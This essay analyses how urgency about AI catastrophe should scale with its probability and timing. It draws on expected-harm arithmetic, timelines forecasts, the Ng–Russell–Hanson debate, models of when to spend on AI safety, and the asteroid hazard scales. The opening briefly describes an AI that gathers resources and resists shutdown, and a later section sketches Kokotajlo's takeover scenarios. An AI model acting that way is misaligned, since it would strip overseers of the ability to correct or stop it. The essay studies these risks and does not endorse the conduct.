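# How the sense of urgency about AI risk should depend on the probability and timing of the threat

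## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI catastrophe here means an event in which advanced artificial intelligence kills most people or permanently takes control from humanity. None has happened, and informed people disagree about how likely one is and when it might come. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes the fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to give them safe goals. In this scenario, a system with a badly specified goal would gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Doubters answer that such systems are a long way off, that present methods may never produce them, and that engineers will have time to learn how to control them.

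The urgency of AI risk must depend somehow on the probability and timing of the threat. Working out how is harder than it looks, because people use "urgent" to describe a harm that is large in expectation, a situation in which waiting makes the outcome much worse, and a feeling of alarm. Any of these can occur without the others.

### A catastrophe forty years away

Suppose a person who is 35 in late 2026 thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe around 2066, when they would be 75. What should they believe and do, and how should they feel?

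Evidence should determine what a person believes about the threat, including whether 10% is a sensible probability, whether 2066 is roughly the right date, and how sure anyone can be of either. What the person should do also depends on facts that have no bearing on the belief, such as what they are able to change and how else they could spend their time. Two people may agree on 10% and 2066, but a civil servant drafting rules for AI companies can do a lot about the risk, while a nurse with two small children can do very little.

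Felt worry is the emotion of fear, dread or anxiety, as distinct from the judgement that a risk is large. Plenty of people are afraid on a plane that they know to be safer than the taxi to the airport. Plenty of smokers accept that the habit has about an even chance of shortening their lives, the figure given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and keep smoking. Psychologists use "subjective risk" to mean a person's overall sense of how serious a danger is. *Risk* reports that this sense depends heavily on things that standard measures of risk leave out, such as whether the person has any control over the danger. Hardly anyone has control over the development of AI, so there is no particular reason to expect the 35-year-old's worry to follow their 10% closely, and whether it should is a separate question.

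### What the 10% contains

The 10% is a degree of belief, based on much less evidence than most percentages that look like it. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that scientists arrive at a 1% yearly chance of a great flood by checking how often a river's annual peak flows, measured at a gauge, have reached each level. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Decision theorists say that a person decides "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and treating a probability as known is a simplification, though often a useful one. The forty-year case makes this simplification with the 10%.

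A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. People tend to ask for a single year and get one, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a single year is nearly useless as a summary. Ord's own timeline for AI powerful enough to take over the world has a median of 2038, but the range that holds 80% of the probability runs from 3 to 100 years away. Someone who hears only "2038" will picture a much narrower range.

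A timeline also leaves open whether the AI does any harm once it exists. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the product of two probabilities, that dangerously capable AI arrives within the period and that it causes disaster if it does, and people can reach the same 10% in different ways. Suppose one person thinks arrival is 80% likely but trusts engineers to handle the AI, and so puts the chance of disaster, given arrival, at 12.5%. Another expects slow progress and thinks arrival is only 20% likely, but puts the chance of disaster, given arrival, at 50%. Both get 10%. If the AI then arrived, the first person's estimate would rise to 12.5% and the second's to 50%. Someone who states only the product leaves out most of the information we need to work out how they should respond to news.

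### Expected harm and hazard rate

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill five billion people comes to 500 million expected deaths. This figure is used to compare risks and is not a prediction of how many people would die. Risk analysts adopted expected harm as the meaning of "risk" after the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power. Some of them now regard it as the only correct meaning, while several philosophers think it leaves out too much.

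That calculation doesn't include the date. A 10% chance next year and a 10% chance in forty years give the same result if the same number of people would die and a later death counts as much as an earlier one.

The hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the coming year given that it has not happened yet, changes with the date. Engineers use the idea for parts that wear out. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the exact form as h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where f(t) is the probability density of a failure at time t and F(t) is the chance that the part has already failed. Dividing by 1 − F(t) restricts the calculation to cases in which the part is still working.

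For whole years the arithmetic is simpler. If the chance is p in every year, the chance of getting through forty years is (1 − p)⁴⁰. If that equals 90%, p is about 0.26%. The same formula also converts an annual chance into a chance over many years. For example, USGS calculates that a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

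The table gives three ways in which a 10% chance of catastrophe could fall across the years.

| Where the 10% falls | Expected deaths | Hazard rate in the coming year | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the next year | 500 million | 10% | 10% |
| At a constant rate over forty years | 500 million | about 0.26% | about 2.6% |
| All between years 36 and 45 | 500 million | 0 | 0 |

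Taken literally, "about forty years from now" describes the bottom row, where the hazard rate stays at zero for 35 years and then jumps to about 1% a year. But I doubt many people have good reason to be that confident about the next 35 years. Someone who says "forty years" and acknowledges the uncertainty probably believes something between the bottom and middle rows.

On the constant-rate version, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.26%, which is similar to risks of death that people already live with. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2022, an American man of 35 has a 0.28% chance of dying within the year from any cause, and a woman of 35 has a 0.13% chance. If the catastrophe would kill them, it roughly doubles the man's risk of dying in the coming year and triples the woman's. Most people of 35 give their ordinary risk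 of death little thought. But ordinary deaths happen one at a time and leave other people to carry on, while a catastrophe would strike most of humanity together, so a risk that seems modest for each person can still be enormous when added up over everybody.

The same table also helps estimate how likely the person is to live to see it. At those death rates, about 63% of men and 75% of women aged 35 live to 75.

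### Three dates

"Forty years away" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the year AI reaches some level of capability, the year the harm occurs, or the year after which nobody can prevent the harm. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people who want to reduce the risk should care about the last of these, the "point of no return", and that it may come years before the others.

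Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the chance to act could be lost. In one, a company has contained a superhuman system but has no idea how to make it safe, while rivals are about to finish their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The conquest might take years more, but the outcome is already fixed. In another, fairly narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, and its use has left politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. The examples show that the order of the dates can vary, since in the persuasion case the chance to act is gone while AI is still weak at nearly everything else. Because the scenarios are invented, they give no evidence about how likely such situations are.

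Influence may also decline gradually over several years, as Kokotajlo allows, rather than end on a single day. The point of no return also depends on the remedy, so a claim that it is "too late" is incomplete unless it names one. If a treaty takes fifteen years to negotiate and bring into force, work on it must start at least fifteen years before it is needed, whereas an order to cut the power to a data centre might still work in the final week.

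Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach certain capabilities, and the dates they published in 2026 range from 2027 to decades away. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has AI taking over the work of a leading company's programmers in mid-2027 if progress continues at three-quarters of the scenario's pace. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives a one-in-four chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive after 2065, even assuming it arrives this century. AGI here means AI that outdoes skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Forty years is now a late but respectable forecast for AGI. It would once have seemed early, because the median on the forecasting site Metaculus used to be fifty years away, according to 80,000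 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

The 35-year-old's date of 2066, however, is for the harm. Someone who accepts the expert panel's median of 2050 for AGI could still expect the harm in 2066 if they think people will gradually lose control of events over the intervening sixteen years. In that case, the point of no return might fall in the 2050s or even the 2040s, and a person who thinks "I have forty years" is overestimating the time left for prevention by a decade or two.

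### Importance and urgency

Importance is how much is at stake, and expected harm is one way to measure it. Urgency, in the practical sense, is how much expected harm grows if protective work starts a year later. A parking meter about to run out is urgent but not very important. Saving for old age is important to a 35-year-old, though few would call it urgent. They have no chance of being a poor pensioner next year, but starting a year later would leave them with less at 75, because savings take decades to grow. Delay can therefore increase expected harm even when the hazard rate, the chance of the harm happening in the coming year, is zero.

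People are not good at separating importance from urgency. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018) reports five experiments in which people chose between tasks with better and worse payoffs. People were more likely to pick the worse task when it falsely seemed urgent, for example because the offer appeared to be about to expire. This held even after the experimenters controlled for sensible reasons to do urgent things first, such as a quicker or more certain reward. Choosing between tasks in an experiment is very different from thinking about the end of the world, so I would not rely heavily on this result. But it does suggest that a near date can attract effort merely by being near, and that a threat expected in 2066 may get less attention than its size and the harm from delay would justify.

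A July 2025 Brookings commentary treats AI catastrophe as important but not urgent. It argues that measures to protect people will become necessary as AI approaches general intelligence, but that there is "still plenty of time" and researchers should put most of their effort into nearer problems. Later evidence has weakened the factual half of this argument. The commentary found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. About a year later, in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one forecaster estimated that AI had doubled the speed of programmers at the leading companies, and another cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgement on a set of checkable tasks.

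A person who still expects the danger in 2066 could make the same argument with later dates, but to conclude that there is plenty of time, they would also have to assume that the protective work can be finished before the point of no return. It is also unsafe to wait until forecasters agree on the year. Forethought compares a politician who picks the most comfortable credible timeline to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be left.

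## When a distant threat calls for action now

### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 a reporter asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, whether computers might be sentient in forty years. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng answered that human-level AI would need very different algorithms from existing ones, but did not say whether forty years would be long enough to find them. He said he wasn't working on the danger for the same reason he wasn't working on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle Mars in a few hundred years, and the settlement may one day be so crowded and polluted that people die there, but nobody can do anything useful about that today. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported a shorter version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation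 on Mars."

The comparison combines a claim about when the threat will arrive with a claim about what early work can achieve. Ng guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and said it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Someone could believe the danger is forty years away and still agree that useful work on it can't begin yet. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng added that the fear itself was harmful, because it was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when AI was about to put people out of work.

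Ng's date looks much less plausible than it did in 2015, now that forty years is a late forecast for AGI. The claim about productive work has held up better, and it is the more serious challenge to a 35-year-old who expects a catastrophe in 2066.

### The asteroid and the aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, replied to Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could know beforehand how long the work would take. Russell also thought that Ng's Mars analogy was a poor one.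 Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

The asteroid example shows that it can make sense to start now on a threat fifty years away. In other ways, the asteroid is a much easier problem than AI. Astronomers who can name the year of an impact also know the object's path and something about its size, and they have official scales for grading the threat. Engineers know that a solution has to change the path. They also have a particular reason to act early, since a small push given decades ahead builds up into a large change of position. And Russell's asteroid is definitely coming, while the catastrophe in the forty-year case has a 10% chance.

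The economist Robin Hanson rejects the analogy in a 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. In his version, people learn only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with them at some future time, and that they will know a lot more a decade before it does. He also compares the warning about AI to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. He argues that in such cases it is usually best to build up general resources and wait. Engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures.

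Hanson also objects that Russell wants the whole field to give up its standard method, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, while sounding as if he wants a few bright people to look into the problem. This criticism seems fair. The point about preparation time supports starting early, but it doesn't settle how much to do.

The comparison with 1500 is less convincing. Nobody in 1500 had heard of uranium or was trying to build a nuclear bomb. In 2026, researchers can experiment on AI systems that already do a large part of a programmer's job, and the companies building the next ones are well known. Still, if the danger in 2066 comes from systems with a very different design, experiments on today's systems may teach us little about them, and Hanson's objection still partly applies.

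Russell's other analogy comes from a talk he gave in London in November 2013. He recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the reaction, yet he described the reaction to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI as "underwhelming". He later turned the story into a joke about email, in which humanity answers the aliens with an automatic out-of-office message.

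Hanson's objection is weaker against this story, because nobody would know what the aliens wanted or could do, and few people would be content to wait until the aliens were ten years away. But it is hard to say what anyone should do in the first year. Most of the sensible ideas (better telescopes, a body that could negotiate for everyone, fewer wars in the meantime) are close to what Hanson calls general resources. The story therefore gives good reason to start early, but little reason to start on any particular defence.

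Russell himself points out another difference, that people have some say over AI. They could slow it down or speed it up, so a date for AI is less fixed than a date for aliens. By 2023 he had become more pessimistic, telling Henshall, a reporter for *TIME*, that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to come before a way to make it safe. He was encouraged, though, by the response to an open letter that March calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and said that with it "humanity returned to the office".

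### What a year's delay costs

A short derivation makes Russell's rule more exact. Let T be the number of years left until the point of no return, and let L be the lead time, the number of years it takes to develop a remedy and put it in place. Nobody knows L, so we give it a probability density f and write F(t) for the probability that L is at most t years. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if no remedy is ready, and H the number of people it would kill. For simplicity, we assume that a remedy works perfectly if it is ready in time and is useless if it is late.

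If work starts today, the remedy is ready in time with probability F(T), and the expected harm that remains is

p × H × [1 − F(T)].

If work starts a year from now, there is one year less to finish it, and the expected harm is

p × H × [1 − F(T − 1)].

The cost of delay is the difference between them:

p × H × [F(T) − F(T − 1)] ≈ p × H × f(T).

The approximation works because the density at T, multiplied by one year, is roughly the probability that the lead time falls within that year. A year's delay matters only if the remedy would otherwise have been finished in the last year available. In other cases, the remedy would be ready in time despite the delay or late even without it.

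To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose p is 10% and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive, instead of the five billion used earlier. Suppose the lead time is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 65 years, so the density is 1/60 for each year in that range. A year's delay then adds 10% times 1/60, or about 0.17 percentage points, to the probability of catastrophe. Across 8 billion lives, that is about 13 million expected deaths.

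A year's delay adds the same number of expected deaths whether the threat is 10 years away or 40, because the threat's timing affects that number only through the probability density of the time a solution will take, which is 1/60 per year in both cases. But with ten years left, work that starts today has an 8% chance of finishing in time, and 733 million expected deaths remain. With forty years left, the chance is 58%, and 333 million remain. The nearer threat is more than twice as bad but, in the practical sense, no more urgent. So someone with no idea how long a solution will take can't argue that a year's delay hardly matters because the threat is forty years away.

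The 13 million is the loss if the whole world starts its effort a year late, whereas one person joining a year late causes only a tiny fraction of that loss.

The result changes a lot if people know roughly how long the lead time is. Suppose it follows a bell curve centred on 10 years, with about two-thirds of the probability between 7 and 13 years. The table compares this with the flat distribution, again for a 10% threat to 8 billion people.

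| Years left | Cost of a year's delay, lead time anywhere from 5 to 65 years | Cost of a year's delay, lead time around 10 years | Expected deaths even if work starts today, lead time around 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 million | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 20 | 13 million | under 1 million | under 1 million |
| 15 | 13 million | 35 million | 38 million |
| 10 | 13 million | 104 million | 400 million |
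| 6 | 13 million | 35 million | 727 million |
| 3 | 0 | 5 million | 792 million |

If a remedy takes around ten years to put in place, there is almost no urgency when the threat is forty years away. Urgency rises steeply as the date approaches, peaks when about ten years are left, and then falls. By the time three years are left, another year's delay adds only 5 million expected deaths, because the remedy would almost certainly be too late anyway. People should then switch to something quicker, such as an order to cut the power to data centres, for which urgency peaks later.

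Ng and Russell can both be right about delay, given their own assumptions. A threat three hundred years away lies beyond any plausible lead time, so f(T) is close to zero and a year's delay does almost no harm. Russell's asteroid is fifty years away and nobody knows how long the project will take, so f is spread over many years and delay does great harm. For the 35-year-old, the harm depends on how likely a remedy is to need about forty years. If the chance that it takes almost exactly that long is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 60, the expected deaths from a year's delay fall from 13 million to 1.6 million.

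### The case for waiting

The calculation treats a year of work today as equal to a year of work later. This is doubtful, because later workers will know more about the threat, and early workers may spend years on kinds of AI system that nobody ends up building.

The most careful early treatment is Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where "existential risk" covers human extinction and comparable permanent disasters. Ord says we are "nearsighted" about time, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then discover that some other risk was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that she should have worked on policy, or that ordinary AI researchers would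 have done the same work anyway. Her choice wasn't foolish, but it exposed her to bad luck she could have avoided by waiting.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. If a year of work today brings the remedy forward by only a tenth of a year, the expected deaths from losing that work fall from 13 million to about 1.3 million.

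But some kinds of work are worth more when done early. If everyone is heading in the wrong direction, a correction saves more effort the sooner it comes. A student who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than one who takes it at 50. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation doubles in two or three decades. Ord guessed that an hour spent early on recruiting people could yield a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He thought labour used in these ways could plausibly produce ten times as much value now as it would later. He therefore advised starting with people, money, skills and influence, and leaving most of the specialised research until the threat was closer. This resembles Hanson's advice to gather general resources, except that Ord wants people to gather them for this purpose and to start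 straight away.

In 2014, when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, Ord recommended putting more effort into this groundwork "over the next decade". That decade ended in 2024, and his median for AI able to take over the world is now 2038, so by his own schedule it is time for the specialised work. But someone who in 2026 expects the danger in 2066 is further from it than Ord thought he was in 2014, so the old advice still fits them quite well.

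### Who will be there to do the work

Ord's account leaves out the people who will start working on the problem later. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that their later work is a reason to focus early work on dangers that may come early. If AI arrives in sixty years, a great many people will have worked on its safety by then, so an extra year of work today will add little, whereas if it arrives in ten, only the people working now can help.

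Cotton-Barratt's model compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). It assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Each doubling of the work then improves the odds by the same amount, and one extra unit is worth less the more there is already. The value of extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios:

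- how likely the soon problem is compared with the later one;
- how relevant today's work is to the soon problem compared with the later one;
- how much total work the later problem will receive compared with the soon one.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these figures, extra work on AI that comes soon was about three times as valuable as extra work on AI that comes later, even though the colleagues thought AI was more than four times as likely to come later.

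A second model makes the opposite assumption, that today's work attracts future workers. Total effort grows exponentially, so adding 1% to it now leaves it 1% larger from then on. The result depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable as the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models. The inputs were uncertain, with guesses for the ratio of total work on the two problems ranging from 1.4 to 30.

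The figure of 0.22 now looks badly out of date. If arrival within 20 years is as likely as arrival in the fifty years after that, and the other guesses stay the same, the models give ratios of 15 and 3, both favouring the soon problem. The other guesses have surely changed too, since far more people work on AI safety than in 2015, so these ratios show only which way the argument has moved. The argument doesn't apply to someone who is completely certain of arrival in 2066, so it matters to the 35-year-old only because they might be wrong about the date.

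More recent work looks more closely at leverage, meaning how much a unit of work done now would reduce the harm if the threat arrived at a given date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated two to ten years from now. In the nearer cases, the risk is higher and fewer people are working on the problem. In the more distant cases, there is more time to build up money and understanding, but governments are also more likely to deal with the problem without help. Researchers who can start immediately do best to aim at the near end of that range, while funders do best to aim at the far end, because it takes time to spend large sums well. The note, which its publishers call rough, considers dates only up to 2045, but it warns that work meant for distant dates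 can't always be delayed without loss. For example, a politician who needs to hold junior office first, or a community of safety researchers in China, may take a decade or two to become influential.

### How fast to spend

Several people have built models of how quickly donors should spend their money on AI safety. Donors can either spend now on research that may be ready if AI comes soon, or invest the money and fund more research later.

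*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model to find the best spending plan for three median AI timelines. If the median is ten years away, donors should spend 5% of their capital a year for the first decade. If it is around 2050, spending should peak at 3% a year. If it is a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. The author also adapted the model to labour, assuming that recruitment and training yield 20% a year. For a 2050 median, the best plan was then to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. The author concludes that a nearer date may call for faster spending if the model is correct, but says that it is not.

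Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more elaborate model and got higher spending rates. If AI safety is hard and the median date for AGI is 2030, they find that donors should spend about 35% of their capital a year in the 2020s. With a median of 2050, donors should spend roughly 5% to 15%, depending on how hard the problem is. Cook and Corlouer estimate that donors actually spend no more than 3%.

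Both models support spending faster when AGI is expected sooner, but for median arrival dates around 2050, their spending rates differ by a factor of about two to five. This is partly because the donors have different goals. The toy model's donor has a reason to save some money, since it is still valuable after AGI arrives safely, while Cook and Corlouer's donor cares only about the chance that things go well.

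Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a conversation between Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson about unfinished research, makes the most extreme recent case for waiting. They argue that donors should keep most of their money until AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because by then the money could plausibly have grown ten- to a hundredfold. Donors might also be able to hire AI researchers by the thousand. But the plan depends on people still being in control of events when the money is spent, and on organisations that can use it well already existing.

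### Work that has to happen in order

The toy model assumes that money turns into research instantly and in any quantity. This removes lead time, which helps explain why the best plan often involves a long wait. Real projects have steps that depend on earlier ones. Builders can't start on the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth, even with ten times as many workers. Ord, who uses the skyscraper example, calls the length of such a chain of steps "serial depth".

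A treaty to limit dangerous AI might take 25 years to put in place. Engineers might first need eight years to invent a reliable way for inspectors to detect a forbidden system. Diplomats might then need ten years to agree on who may inspect whom, and legislatures another seven to ratify the treaty and set up the inspectorate. If the treaty has to be in force by 2066, work must start by 2041. People would know more if they waited until 2050, but the treaty would then be late, and even a very large sum of money in 2060 couldn't make up the lost time.

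How long it is safe to wait for better information therefore depends on the lead time. If we know that a remedy takes about 10 years and that the deadline is 40 years away, we have around 30 years to spare, and it would be sensible to use some of them to learn more. But if we think the remedy could take anything from 5 to 65 years, with every length equally likely, there is a 42% chance that we are already too late. Hanson wants to wait because we know so little about the systems that will be dangerous, but that ignorance also leaves us little reason to be confident that making them safe will be quick.

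Some of the better information will come from the ordinary progress of AI, whether or not anyone is worried, but much of it will come from people who try to solve the problem early and find out which parts are hard. Ord accepts, as an exception to his own advice, that some specialised research may have to come early to show whether a risk is credible, or to win the subject enough academic respect to attract more researchers.

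There isn't much evidence about how long these chains are. Ord was less sure about serial depth than about anything else in his analysis, and the examples he knew of from business covered a couple of years at most. Cook and Corlouer found that donors should spend faster when research is either highly sequential or highly parallel, but they had no explanation yet for the sequential result. AI itself may shorten some steps. A research problem that would take people ten years might take a large team of AI systems a few weeks. Negotiations, elections and trial periods are harder to speed up, because they depend on people agreeing or on waiting to see what happens. So the argument from sequence is probably stronger for laws and institutions than for technical research.

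### Does a later death count for less?

So far a death in 2066 has counted the same as a death next year. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of r a year, a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t as much as the same harm today. For a harm forty years away, that is 31% as much at a 3% rate and 67% as much at a 1% rate.

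With discounting, the date of the threat matters again in the flat-distribution example. At 3%, the 13 million expected deaths from a year's delay count as about 10 million if the threat is ten years away and about 4 million if it is forty years away. A threat three hundred years away counts for about a seven-thousandth as much as the same threat today, so discounting can justify ignoring it, but 4 million deaths is still far too many to ignore.

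Whether to discount future deaths depends on the reason for discounting. Economists expect people in 2066 to be richer than people today, so an extra hundred dollars will do less for them. That is a good reason to discount money but not deaths, because dying is no smaller a loss for a richer person.

Money can also earn a return, which matters when deciding when to spend it. A hundred dollars invested at 3% above inflation will be worth $326 in 2066, and it might save more lives then than it would now. Models of spending already include this return, so discounting future deaths by 3% a year as well would count it twice.

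One reason to discount the future that does apply to lives is the chance that the future never arrives. Cotton-Barratt includes it because something else may destroy humanity or ruin our preparations first, and work whose benefits come later is more exposed to this risk. This risk is also easy to double-count. If the 10% is the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, it already accounts for the possibility that a nuclear war destroys humanity first. It should be reduced only if it means the probability given that humanity survives to the 2060s.

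The size of this discount also matters. Cook and Corlouer use a standard rate of 2% a year, which covers both other catastrophes and progress by other researchers. If it covered catastrophes alone, it would imply a 55% chance of one within forty years, which seems far too high. Discounting doesn't always favour delay. In their model, a higher rate means that donors should spend more now, because savings are worth less if they may never be of use.

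That leaves the idea that a harm matters less simply because it is later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today would outweigh three deaths in 2066 and more than two million deaths five centuries from now. Defenders point out that people prefer to have good things sooner, and argue that public policy should respect that preference. But preferring a holiday this year to one next year is a choice about one's own life. It doesn't follow that a stranger's death may be treated as a third as bad because it will happen in 2066. The 35-year-old can reasonably give less weight to their own stake, since they may not live to 75, but that is no reason to give less weight to anyone else's.

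People who do discount should apply the same rate to the benefits of AI, which slowing AI down would delay. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes a "person-affecting" stance, which roughly means asking what is best for people who already exist, all of whom will die unless medicine improves dramatically. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. If his assumptions are right, a long delay would also lead to many deaths. Someone who also cares about everyone who could be born after 2066 will accept much less risk to reach AGI sooner.

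## How astronomers grade concern by probability, size and date

Russell's imaginary asteroid was certain to hit the Earth, but real asteroid warnings come with a probability, usually a small one. Astronomers grade how much attention each warning deserves on two scales, one for the public and one for specialists. The two scales treat the date of the possible impact differently.

### The Torino scale

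The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale in 1999. At its launch, Richard Binzel, the MIT professor who created it, told the European Space Agency that it is hard to know "what level of anxiety we should assign to an approaching asteroid".

The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10. According to NASA, the number reflects how likely a collision is and how much damage it would do, but not how soon it would come. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) point out in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* that an impact 90 days away gets the same number as an identical one 90 years away. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, the paper that introduced the scale, Binzel recommended that astronomers always report the number "inseparably with the date of close encounter".

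The advice for each level also depends on the date. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that would cause local destruction. Attention from the public and officials is "merited if the encounter is less than a decade away". If it is further off, only astronomers need to take an interest.

| Torino level | Threat | Advice | How near the encounter must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction | The public and officials should pay attention | Under 10 years |
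| 5 | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Governments may need contingency plans | Under 10 years |
| 6 | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | Governments may need contingency plans | Under 30 years |
| 7 | Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe, from a very close encounter | Countries should plan together | Within 100 years |

Levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions.

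The advice on public attention dates from 2005. The original scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* reported that this sometimes frightened people more than astronomers had expected. Binzel called that "the opposite of what was intended". The revision changed only the wording, not the calculations behind the numbers (Rayl, 2005).

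The horizon in the table grows from ten years to a hundred as the possible damage grows. A committee set these horizons by judgement, but they agree with the formula for the harm from delay, in which a larger death toll can offset a smaller chance that a remedy will take all the time left. A bigger asteroid is also harder to push off course, so deflecting it probably requires more lead time.

### The Palermo scale

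Nearly all the possible impacts that astronomers find score 0 on the Torino scale, which is no help to someone deciding where to point a telescope. Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo scale for specialists. They start with "expected energy", the probability of an impact multiplied by the energy it would release. Like expected harm, this takes no account of the date. They then compare the threat with the background risk, meaning the chance that some asteroid or comet will hit at least as hard before the date in question:

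score = log₁₀ [P / (b × T)]

Here P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and b is the yearly chance of an impact at least as large. Chesley and colleagues set b at 0.03 / E^0.8, where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. This rate is based largely on craters on the Moon.

Suppose an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in four years with an energy of 8 megatons. The formula gives a background rate of about 0.57% a year, or one such impact every 176 years. Over four years that adds up to 2.3%. Dividing 3% by 2.3% gives 1.3, and the logarithm of 1.3 is about +0.1.

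If the same asteroid were due in forty years, the background risk would be ten times as large, at 23%, so the ratio would fall to 0.13 and the score to about −0.9. Each tenfold increase in the time left lowers the score by 1, because the logarithm of 10 is 1.

According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a score of 0 means the threat is as likely as the background risk. A score of −2 means it is 1% as likely, and +2 means it is 100 times as likely. A score above 0 is generally reason for some concern.

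The Palermo score is lower for later impact dates because a longer wait leaves more time for some other asteroid to hit first. The score does not discount later deaths or account for how long it takes to build a defence. Chesley and colleagues say the scale reflects urgency "in a natural way", but it does so only roughly. If the probability stays the same, the score keeps rising until the day of the impact, whereas practical urgency falls once it is too late for a remedy to work.

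On this scale too, a larger impact can score as high as a smaller one that is sooner. Ten times the energy adds 0.8 to the score, which offsets a wait about six times as long. A 1% chance of an 8-megaton impact exceeds the background only if the impact is less than two years away, but a 1% chance of a 1,000-megaton impact exceeds it from 84 years away. Size raises the score only because larger impacts are rarer, and the formula has no separate term for how many people would die.

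Chesley and colleagues tested the scale on Eros, a huge asteroid with roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. The expected energy is 160 megatons, far more than for any of the 23 nearer threats they list. Yet it scores only −3.9, and they conclude that the impact may be "of very serious concern for future Earthlings, but not for us".

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

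The most serious recent test of these rules began on 27 December 2024, when a telescope in Chile found an asteroid about 60 metres across. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). Within three days it was at Torino level 1, which two or three asteroids reach each year. On 27 January 2025, three centres in America and Europe agreed that the probability had passed 1%. That put the asteroid at level 3, and the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first warning outside an exercise.

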